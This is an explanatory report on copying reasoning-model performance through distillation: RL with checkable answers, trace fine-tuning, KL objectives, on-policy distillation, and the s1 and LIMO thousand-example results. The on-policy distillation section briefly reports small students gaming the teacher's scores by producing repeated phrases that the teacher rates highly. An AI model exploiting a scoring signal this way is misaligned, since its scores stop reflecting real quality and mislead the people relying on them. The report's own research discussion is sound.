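# Cheap replication of reasoning performance through distillation and small curated datasets

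## What reasoning models are and how they can be copied

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, in September 2024, after training it with large-scale reinforcement learning. Within months, other groups got much of the same improvement on mathematics and science tests by taking an existing language model and training it further on the written working of a stronger reasoning model, in some cases with only about a thousand examples. This is called distillation. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student.

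Researchers disagree about what the shortcut shows. Following the disagreement takes some knowledge of how developers train these models and how they keep score.

### From pretraining to reasoning

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a developer runs a huge body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue almost any text and has learned a good deal of mathematics and code, but it is unreliable on hard problems.

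Fine-tuning continues the same next-token training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. It is cheap, because the pretrained parameters already hold most of what the model needs. The difficulty is getting the answers. Human-written solutions tend to leave out the reflection and checking that a learner would profit from, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, point out. (The term "base model" here means the already pretrained model from which reasoning training starts, even if its developer has also fine-tuned it to follow instructions.)

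Reinforcement learning with checkable answers needs no written solutions at all, only problems whose answers a program can verify. DeepSeek's version goes like this. The model writes 16 attempts at a question. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the attempt against test cases if the task is to write code, and gives each attempt a reward. The training algorithm then scores each attempt against its own group:

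advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The right attempts get an advantage of about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. The method therefore depends on the model sometimes succeeding before it has been trained to, which matters for the later question of what was already in the base model.

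DeepSeek applied this method to V3's base model for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, about 5.3 million attempts in total. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The attempts grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although nobody had written them into the training data for the model to imitate. DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero, and made the more readable R1 by adding rounds of fine-tuning and further reinforcement learning.

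Other developers have combined training methods differently. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Phi-4-reasoning, which Microsoft fine-tuned on selected reasoning traces, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which was also trained with reinforcement learning.

### What a trace looks like

A reasoning trace is the working that a reasoning model writes for one problem, together with its answer. Take the question of how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5 but not by both. An invented trace, much shorter than a real one, might run:

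> Multiples of 3 below 100: 33. Multiples of 5: 100 / 5 = 20. Wait, 100 itself is not below 100, so 19. Multiples of both are multiples of 15: 15, 30, 45, 60, 75, 90, so 6. Then 33 + 19 − 6 = 46. But that still counts the numbers divisible by both, once each, and the question rules them out. Take away 6 again: 40. Quick check with numbers below 16: 3, 5, 6, 9, 10, 12 makes six, and 5 + 3 − 2 = 6. Good. Answer: 40.

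On the AIME leaderboard kept by Vals AI, a benchmarking company, R1 used about 10,000 tokens per competition question, while the ordinary chat model GPT-4o used about 1,300. R1's reasoning trace includes the mistakes, corrections and checks that a textbook would leave out, and a student model trained on the trace learns to predict those tokens too. A rival would therefore want the traces rather than just an answer key, which gives only one number per problem.

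OpenAI hid the raw reasoning traces of o1-preview and showed users a model-written summary instead. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the post that introduced the model on 12 September 2024, lists "competitive advantage" among the reasons, along with user experience and the option of monitoring the unaltered traces. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters and train them further. R1 scored about the same as the then-current version of o1 on the 2024 competition (79.8% against 79.2%). DeepSeek put it under the permissive MIT licence, explicitly allowed others to fine-tune on its outputs, and released six smaller models distilled from it. The company's press release, as it appears in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, adds that paying users of the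 programming interface also get the chain of thought. Anyone could now use R1 as a teacher for distillation, though Google's Gemini had also displayed its traces for a while, and some prominent early research built on them, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*.

### The benchmarks

The distillation experiments repeatedly use four tests. The scores below come from Vals AI, which ran o1 and the later models under the same conditions.

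| Benchmark | Task | Problems | o1 | Best by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Competition mathematics, whole-number answers | 30 a year | 71.5% | 98.1% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics, easy to hard | 500 | 90.4% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, four options | 198 | 73.2% | 95.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems | over 1,000 | 50.3% | 90.5% |

AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, for high-school students who did well in an earlier round. Each exam has 15 questions, every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, and the median contestant gets four to six right. There are two exams a year, for a total of 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises a model's score by 3.3 percentage points. A gap of a few points between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Testers usually run a model on the exam many times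 and average the scores (DeepSeek took 64 samples per question). This reduces the random variation between attempts, but the results still depend on a small set of questions.

MATH-500 is a sample from 12,500 competition problems across seven subjects and five difficulty levels. Vals AI drew its own 500, so its scores differ slightly from those that developers report. GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, and covers biology, physics and chemistry. On the full set of 448 questions, experts scored 65%, while skilled non-experts with half an hour and open web access scored 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Guessing would score 25%. Diamond is the subset that the experts got right and most non-experts got wrong.

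LiveCodeBench is designed to limit contamination, the leaking of test problems into training data. Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collected problems from three contest websites and tagged each with its release date, so that testers can use only problems newer than the model. A program counts as correct only if it passes every hidden test. They found that one DeepSeek model did far worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onwards, the month of its release, than on older ones, which suggests that it had seen the older ones in training. The collection has grown from 511 problems in May 2024 to 1,055 in the release that EvalScope's *live_code_bench* page documents. The other three benchmarks have weaker protection. DeepSeek filtered its training data for word sequences that matched test questions, but the *DeepSeek-R1* paper acknowledges that such a filter misses paraphrases.

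Vals AI no longer runs AIME, *MATH 500*, *GPQA Diamond* or *LiveCodeBench* on new models because scores have saturated, according to its archived pages for these benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page. The scores from early 2025 are therefore out of date, but they are still good evidence of how far a student model closed the gap to its teacher at the time.

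### Keeping score

Most results come as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is right. Testers estimate it by sampling many attempts at each problem and averaging. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Generate n attempts at a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

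pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. With 10 attempts of which 2 are right, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. The final score is the average over all problems.

Pass@1 and pass@k can differ widely. Chen and colleagues' code model Codex solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. But pass@100 assumes an "oracle", as they call it, that can pick out the correct attempt, and a user without an answer key doesn't have one. A majority vote needs no oracle but improves scores less. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score on the 2024 AIME from 74% to 83%. In the study of distillation, pass@k is mainly useful for testing what the base model can already do. If a student model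 solves a problem once in a hundred tries before distillation, it could already produce correct working for that problem, even if its pass@1 is low.

To compare students that start from different places, this report uses the recovered gain:

recovered gain = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

A student that scores 20% before training and 65% after, with a teacher at 80%, has recovered 45 of the 60 points that separated it from the teacher, or 75% of the gap. This measure is unreliable when the gap is small. A student that goes from 70% to 77% under the same teacher has recovered 70% of the gap, but on a 30-question exam one more correct answer would push that figure past 100%.

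The last piece of arithmetic concerns training compute, the number of operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student with one pass through a thousand traces of 10,000 tokens each takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth as much.

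That comparison understates what the student required, since it leaves out the student's own pretraining and everything that went into the teacher. The rule also fits reinforcement learning badly, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them, which adds about two operations per parameter per token. Interconnects notes that generating these attempts takes most of the machine time.

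### The central claim and what people infer from it

This report examines the claim that a developer can reproduce much of the measured gain from a large reinforcement learning run by fine-tuning an existing model on a small set of a stronger model's reasoning traces. The best-known example is s1, a model with 32 billion parameters fine-tuned on 1,000 examples. Its developers, simplescaling, report that it scored 56.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% for o1-preview (OpenAI's own figure is 44.6%) and 79.8% for R1. They describe s1 as matching o1-preview. With a technique that makes it reason for longer, s1 also scored higher than o1-preview on MATH-500 (93.0% against 81.4%). But it scored lower on the first AIME paper of 2025 (26.7% against 37.5%) and on GPQA Diamond (59.6% against 75.2%), so how much of the gain it reproduces depends on the test.

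Four inferences have grown out of results like this, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

The most theoretical explanation is that the ability was latent. A thousand examples seem too few to teach a model mathematics, so perhaps they only elicit what the base model could already do. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reaches a similar view from its work on reinforcement learning, crediting pretrained models with "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". But it also reports that DeepSeek-V3's pretraining text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so some of the seemingly latent ability may have come from earlier, unplanned distillation.

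If traces are enough to reproduce a capability, what a later developer spends to do so (the copying cost) falls far below what the first developer spent to develop it (the discovery cost). Anthropic made this argument in 2026 when it accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models, and said competitors can acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". Anthropic has an interest in the claim, and the size of the fraction is an empirical question.

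Cheap copying would in turn make training compute a poor guide to capability. The fine-tuning that produced s1 added almost nothing to the compute used to train its base model, so an observer who looked only at FLOP would expect the two models to perform alike. Whether this discredits compute as a measure depends partly on how it is counted, because the student's total leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

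The inference that matters most directly for competition is that reasoning gains spread fast. The capability lag, the time between a score first being reached at the frontier and another developer matching it, should shrink to the time needed to collect traces and fine-tune. Interconnects doubts that this still holds for the best models. Those models now need reinforcement learning at scale, in which a model must learn from its own attempts, and a teacher's traces cannot replace them.

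## Three ways to train a student on a teacher

A student can learn from the teacher's traces, from the probabilities the teacher gave to tokens it didn't generate, or from the teacher's scores for each token in the student's own attempts. The second and third methods require more access to the teacher.

| Method | Training text comes from | Teacher supplies | Access the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
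| Trace fine-tuning | The teacher | Written traces | Output text |
| Probability matching | A fixed dataset, often teacher-written | A probability for every possible next token | The teacher's probabilities and a shared vocabulary |
| On-policy distillation | The student | A probability for each token the student wrote | A way to score any text with the teacher, and a shared vocabulary |

### Trace fine-tuning

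Take a problem x and a teacher-written trace y. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is

loss = −Σ log S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here S is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the problem and the trace so far, and the sum runs over every token in the trace. A token to which the student gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 1% adds 4.6. Training therefore changes the student most where it gave the teacher's token a low probability. This loss is called the negative log-likelihood. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for reasoning traces.

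The method needs only text, so it works with a teacher available only through a paid interface, as long as the interface shows the reasoning traces. Several closed models hide them.

Training a student on a teacher's outputs looks like ordinary fine-tuning, but the reason to call it distillation comes from machine translation. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) wanted a small translation model to match a large one's probabilities over all complete translations of a sentence. This required a sum over exponentially many translations, so they instead trained the student on one translation per sentence, the most probable one that a search through the teacher's outputs could find. For German to English, this translation held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability, yet the small model roughly matched the large one. Developers of reasoning models usually sample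 traces at random from the teacher, which gives an unbiased estimate of the full sum, though with one trace per problem the estimate is based on a single draw.

### Probability matching

The older method keeps the information that sampling throws away. In Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the student learns to reproduce the teacher's whole probability distribution. For a language model, the loss at one position is

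loss = −Σ T(v) log S(v)

where T(v) and S(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Trace fine-tuning is the case in which one token gets all the weight.

The probabilities of wrong answers are informative too. An image classifier may give a photo of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot, and the ratio reflects how the classifier generalises. Such small probabilities barely affect the loss, so Hinton and his co-authors divided the models' raw scores by a "temperature" above 1 before turning them into probabilities, which gives unlikely answers more weight.

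They tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities, it made 74 errors, closing 91% of the gap. In another test, they removed every 3 from the distillation data. After they corrected a single parameter that biased the student against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits.

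*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) calls this white-box distillation, as opposed to black-box distillation, which uses only the teacher's text. An open-weight teacher gives a developer everything needed for white-box distillation, as long as the teacher and student divide text into the same tokens.

### What forward and reverse KL punish

Minimising the loss above is the same as minimising a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

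KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on their order. Forward KL is KL(teacher‖student), and reverse KL is KL(student‖teacher).

Suppose a model is starting the next step of an algebra problem, and its vocabulary has only three tokens: "factor", "expand" and "guess". The teacher usually factors, often expands and almost never guesses. One student spreads its probability too broadly across the three tokens, and a second student concentrates it on one.

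| | Teacher | Broad student | Narrow student |
|---|---|---|---|
| "factor" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| "expand" | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| "guess" | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

The two measures rank the students in opposite order. Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it penalizes the narrow student heavily for neglecting "expand". That term alone is 0.39 × log(0.39 / 0.02), or 1.16. The broad student's guessing has little effect because the teacher almost never guesses. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's probability, so it penalizes the broad student by 0.30 × log(0.30 / 0.01), or 1.02, for guessing thirty times as often as the teacher. The narrow student's neglect of "expand" now has little effect, even though the teacher uses that method 39% of the time.

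A student with enough capacity, trained perfectly, would match the teacher under either forward or reverse KL, but *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that these conditions rarely hold for language models. Gu and colleagues argue for reverse KL because a small student can't cover everything that a large teacher might write. Forward KL pushes the student to cover it all anyway, so the student puts probability on text that the teacher would almost never produce. But *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) found that outputs became less diverse as the objective moved from forward to reverse KL, and that the better choice depended on the task.

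### Why a student should practise on its own text

Trace fine-tuning and probability matching on a fixed dataset both train the student on text it did not write. When the student later solves a problem alone, each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. One odd step leaves it with a partial solution unlike any in the teacher's traces, and because it was not trained on such text, it is more likely to make another odd step.

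Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) studied this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, using programs that learn to drive or play video games from an expert's demonstrations. If a learner errs with probability ε in situations the expert encounters, it can make up to n²ε mistakes over n steps of acting on its own. If ε is instead its error rate in the situations it gets itself into, the expected number is nε. For 1,000 steps and an error rate of 1 in 100,000, that is up to 10 mistakes compared with 0.01. In their algorithm, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert shows what it would have done in each situation that came up, those answers are added to the training data, and the process repeats.

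These are worst-case bounds, and later theory has weakened the case for treating them as a general rule. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case the quadratic growth remains even when the learner can query the expert. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that with the logarithmic loss, which trace fine-tuning uses, the amount of data needed to imitate a deterministic expert doesn't have to grow with the number of steps. That result doesn't settle the matter for reasoning traces, because a teacher whose outputs are sampled at random is not deterministic, so how much the student's own text helps has to be measured.

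On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. In its usual form it goes like this:

1. The student writes an attempt at a problem.
2. The teacher processes the attempt in a single pass, which yields the probability it would have given to each token.
3. Each token gets the score log T(yₜ) − log S(yₜ).
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

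Training on this score minimises reverse KL at each position, averaged over the student's attempts. In the algebra example, the broad student gets −3.4 whenever it writes "guess" and +0.4 when it writes "factor". The score replaces the advantage in DeepSeek's method, which gave every token in an attempt the same number. Scoring requires no answer key, and the attempt can be unfinished.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) gives an example of which tokens the scores penalize. A small student treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning get large penalties. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it follows from the text before it.

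On-policy distillation can only reinforce tokens that the student already writes at least occasionally. The narrow student, for example, would receive +3.0 for "expand", but it writes that token only once in fifty attempts. Developers therefore usually begin with trace fine-tuning, which can introduce new behaviors, and follow it with on-policy distillation.

A student can also get high scores from its teacher for bad text. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low value always means the teacher assigns high probability to the student's behaviour. But Gu and colleagues saw small students produce degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that their teacher scored highly. Once a phrase has appeared several times, another repetition is the likely continuation. To counter this, they sampled from a mix of the student's and teacher's probabilities.

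Sampling from the student and using reverse KL are separate choices. Agarwal and colleagues also scored student-written text with forward KL. For students of 77 million to 800 million parameters, their on-policy distillation improved arithmetic reasoning 1.9 times as much as standard distillation methods.

### On-policy distillation against reinforcement learning

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, contains the best-known comparison. The team first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models. It then trained one copy of that model with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, using only math and code problems.

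| 8B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| After reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| After on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher than reinforcement learning on every test and used a tenth of the GPU hours. The teacher was either the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, which scores 81.4% on AIME 2024, or the largest Qwen3, which scores 85.7%. Distillation closed 73% of the gap that remained between student and teacher after trace fine-tuning if the teacher was the smaller model, or 63% if it was the larger one. It also raised pass@64 in both AIME years, though by only one problem each, while reinforcement learning left it unchanged.

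The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher, and the Qwen team had trained both candidate teachers with reinforcement learning. The table therefore compares the hours a small model needs to find good reasoning through its own trial and error with the hours needed to teach it reasoning that a larger model has already found. It doesn't show that a developer could skip reinforcement learning.

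To replicate the result, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 traces and reached 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 problems, then raised the score to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% through trace fine-tuning would have taken about 2 million traces, and that on-policy distillation used 9 times less compute if the traces already exist and 30 times less if the teacher has to generate them. The lab got the 2-million figure by extending a trend line, and nobody ran that training, so the savings estimates depend on the extrapolation.

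A second experiment in the same study is a cleaner comparison because the teacher and student have the same size and starting point. The lab trained the base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. The lab estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute, counting the shorter attempts and smaller batches it allows. It attributes the difference to scoring every token, which lets the student learn more from each attempt. On this view, most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to searching for a good strategy, and once one model has found it, another can learn it without repeating the search.

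The lab then cut the training set to a single problem, a calculus limit. Over 20 steps the student generated 5,120 attempts at it and ended up roughly matching the teacher on AIME. One problem was enough because each attempt produced different text, and the teacher scored all of it. The number of problems is therefore a poor measure of how much feedback a student has received from its teacher.

### Merging several specialists into one model

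By 2026 developers were also using on-policy distillation to combine the skills of several models. Reinforcement learning on one kind of task tends to erode skills that a model gained on another, so developers train a separate specialist for each field and then distil all of them into a single student. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe this procedure, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They fine-tune one model on a broad mixture of data, copy it, and train each copy with reinforcement learning in one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. The student starts from the same fine-tuned model and attempts problems from every field, and the specialist for that field scores each attempt.

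They tested it on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with three specialists. Averaged over the three fields, the merged student's recovered gain was 94%, compared with 88% for reinforcement learning on all three fields at once, 82% for fine-tuning on the specialists' traces, and 33% for simply averaging the specialists' parameters. Fine-tuning on traces slightly surpassed the specialist at following instructions but closed only 65% of the gap in software engineering, where a model works through up to 50 rounds of interaction and has many chances to drift. On Xiaomi's much larger MiMo-V2-Flash, the merged student matched or beat its specialists on five of seven benchmarks. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives Xiaomi's own formula for that model, which adds a reward for the outcome to the teacher's scores, so distillation and reinforcement learning can overlap in practice.

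The method spread quickly. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers use it, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialist models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that the teachers are usually no larger than the student. They are versions of the same model with extra training in one field. Because the distillation happens inside a single company that paid for the reinforcement learning itself, a lab's heavy use of distillation is not evidence that it copied anyone.

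A shared origin between teacher and student seems to matter. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen3 model, the student's AIME 2026 score fell to 51.6%, below its 54.5% before distillation. With one version of the loss, training collapsed. Distillation can be difficult even when the specialists share an ancestor. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a student recovered the skill of a finance teacher trained with reinforcement learning but struggled with tool-use and medical teachers trained with further fine-tuning instead.

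It is less clear that the student has to write the text itself. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports that trace fine-tuning matched the accuracy of on-policy distillation once the researchers tuned the training settings and filtered the traces. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites another study with a similar finding, in which merging parameters also recovered most of the gains. Some of on-policy distillation's advantage in earlier comparisons may have come from poor tuning of the alternatives.

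### Borderline cases

Developers use models to help train other models in many ways. If all of them counted as distillation, claims about cheap copying would be impossible to test. The term is more useful when limited to cases where the student learns to match text or probabilities produced by a teacher.

A model that only grades a student's responses does not count as a teacher. In one stage of Qwen3's training, an older Qwen model scored each response by comparing it with a reference answer. This differs from on-policy distillation, even though in both the student writes and another model scores. On-policy distillation can at best produce a copy of the teacher, while a student with a grader is rewarded for any response that scores well, including solutions the grader could not have written. The student also receives less information from a grader, only one number per response. Nathan Lambert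 argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that using the strongest closed models as graders would be unaffordable and bring little improvement, and that distillation works mainly through fine-tuning on their text.

A model that rewrites existing data is harder to classify. Luo and colleagues trained one to remove abandoned lines of reasoning from R1's traces without changing the answers. It makes more sense to call this distillation from R1 with an editor in between, because the rewriter worked from R1's solution and the reasoning is still R1's. The rewriter is a teacher only in the literal sense that the student learns to predict its tokens. If a model instead fills in the missing reasoning behind a bare human-written answer, that model is the teacher.

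Training a model on its own filtered answers is closer to reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest. The Qwen team did this to preserve Qwen3's reasoning while teaching it to also answer without reasoning. Any gain in correctness comes from the checker. Without a filter, the model may not improve. When Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered answers, the model got worse at following instructions.

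The same answers become distillation data if a developer gives them to a different model, or to an earlier version of the same one. Training still counts as distillation by the test above even when the teacher and student share every parameter. For its coding model Composer 2.5, the software company Cursor put a hint about the desired behaviour into the model's input, then trained the model to produce the same probabilities without the hint.

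## Results from about a thousand curated examples

Trace fine-tuning is the simplest kind of distillation, and in early 2025 two academic teams reported that it needed very little data. Researchers at Stanford, the University of Washington and two other institutions trained s1 on 1,000 traces, and researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and elsewhere trained LIMO on 817. Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba's Qwen team had already tuned to follow instructions. Neither team did any reinforcement learning of its own.

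### How s1's developers picked a thousand questions

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half were mathematics problems from websites, and the rest included science olympiads, old AIME papers, law-school admission tests and 999 crossword puzzles. The team put every question to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and saved its reasoning trace and answer. Then it cut the collection down:

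1. For quality, it dropped questions on which the Gemini interface had returned an error (54,116 left) and those with broken formatting, such as references to missing images (51,581 left).
2. For difficulty, it dropped every question that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or its 7-billion-parameter sibling could answer. That left 24,496.
3. For diversity, it had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort the questions into fields such as geometry or thermodynamics. A program then drew a field at random and a question from that field, and repeated this until it had 1,000.

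The final sampling step strongly favoured questions with long reasoning traces, on the assumption that harder problems need more thinking. The program ranked a field's questions by trace length and halved the probability of selection with each step down the ranking, so the question with the longest trace had about a 50% chance of being chosen.

But the team chose 384 of the thousand questions differently. It included questions from AIME, GPQA and the MATH collection that Gemini had answered correctly (from MATH, only those with long traces). The three benchmarks on which it later tested the model came from the same sources, so more than a third of the training set was practice for those tests. This isn't leakage in the usual sense, because the team removed questions that shared long word sequences with the test questions.

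An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the final thousand traces correct. The team kept the rest because it wanted the student model to learn the process of reasoning. Fine-tuning ran through the thousand examples five times and took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

One experiment showed that the ends of the traces matter. The team cut training examples off at 4,096 tokens, which removed the ending from 74% of them. The resulting student averaged 20,721 tokens of thinking per AIME problem and scored 30.0%, while a student trained on whole traces averaged 6,984 tokens and scored 50.0%. The first student was slow to stop because most of its training traces were cut off before the answer.

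### Budget forcing

s1's other ingredient works only when the model is in use, and changes none of its parameters. The model ends its thinking with a special marker and then writes its answer. Budget forcing controls when that marker appears. To cut thinking short, the program inserts the marker itself, and the model has to answer with what it has. To prolong thinking, the program blocks the marker and appends the word "Wait". In the team's example, s1 counts the letter r in "raspberry", arrives at two and tries to stop. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

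On AIME 2024, s1 scored 50.0% without budget forcing, 53.3% when the program blocked the marker twice and 56.7% when it did so four times. Those gains are one and two extra problems out of 30. They flattened out at six times, and blocking the marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops. The choice of word had an effect of the same size, since "Hmm" and "Alternatively" left the score at 50.0%. Blocking the marker four times gained three problems on AIME 2025, so the effect may be real, but it is small compared with that of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on traces raised the Qwen model's AIME 2024 score by 23 points, from 26.7% to 50.0%, and budget forcing added 7.

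The paper's abstract reports that s1 beats o1-preview on competition mathematics "by up to 27%". This is the relative difference between s1's score of 56.7 and o1-preview's 44.6. The absolute difference is 12 points, or fewer than four problems.

### What careful selection added

To test whether the filtering mattered, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on other selections from the same pool. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals for the difference from the curated set, in percentage points.

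| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct) | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| Curated 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Random 1,000 | 36.7% (−27 to −3) | 90.6% (−4.8 to 0.0) | 52.0% (−12.6 to 2.5) |
| 1,000 chosen only for diversity | 26.7% (−40.0 to −10.0) | 91.2% (−4.0 to 0.2) | 54.6% (−10.1 to 5.1) |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% (−13.3 to 20.0) | 92.8% (−2.6 to 2.2) | 58.1% (−6.6 to 8.6) |

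The evidence for curation comes mostly from AIME, where the random thousand solved four fewer problems than the curated thousand and the diverse thousand did no better than the untrained model. On MATH-500, the random thousand raised the score by 6.6 points, compared with 9.0 for the curated thousand. On GPQA, every interval for the difference from the curated set includes zero. The thousand longest traces scored slightly higher than the curated set on GPQA, but their interval on AIME ran from −36.7 to 0.0. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, and the results could also change with a second random thousand or another training run.

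s1 became famous because training on its curated thousand examples took 7 H100 hours, compared with 394 for the full pool of 59,000, and produced similar scores. However, the AIME interval for the full set ranges from four problems worse than the curated set to six problems better. It would be safer to conclude that most of the gain comes from the first thousand examples than that the other 58,000 are useless. Developers who follow the recipe also still have to generate teacher traces for the whole pool before discarding most of them, because the selection ranks questions by the length of Gemini's traces.

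### The same questions with R1's traces

A week after releasing s1, the team released s1.1. They used the same thousand questions and training method but replaced Gemini's traces with traces from DeepSeek's R1.

| Without budget forcing | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 (Gemini traces) | 50.0% | 26.7% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1.1 (R1 traces) | 56.7% | 50.0% | 94.4% | 60.6% |

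Replacing Gemini's traces with R1's made no difference on AIME 2024, where s1 and s1.1 both score 56.7% with budget forcing. On the first AIME paper of 2025, however, simplescaling reports that s1.1 solved nine of 15 problems (60.0%), up from four for s1. The grader judged 63.0% of R1's traces correct, compared with 53.6% of Gemini's, but that difference hardly seems enough to explain the whole improvement. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried Claude 3.7 as the teacher and got worse results than with R1.

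### LIMO

The first version of LIMO, released in February 2025, used 817 examples and scored 57.1% on AIME 2024. The second, dated 30 July 2025 in the project's code repository (GAIR-NLP's *LIMO*, 2025), has a new dataset of 800 examples, a new model and a revised paper, and scored 63.3%.

To build the revised *LIMO* dataset, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started with tens of millions of mathematics problems and removed any that a small mathematics model could solve within four attempts. A much stronger model, one of those DeepSeek had distilled from R1, then tried each remaining problem 32 times, and the team kept those it solved only one to three times. That left 2,125 very hard but solvable problems.

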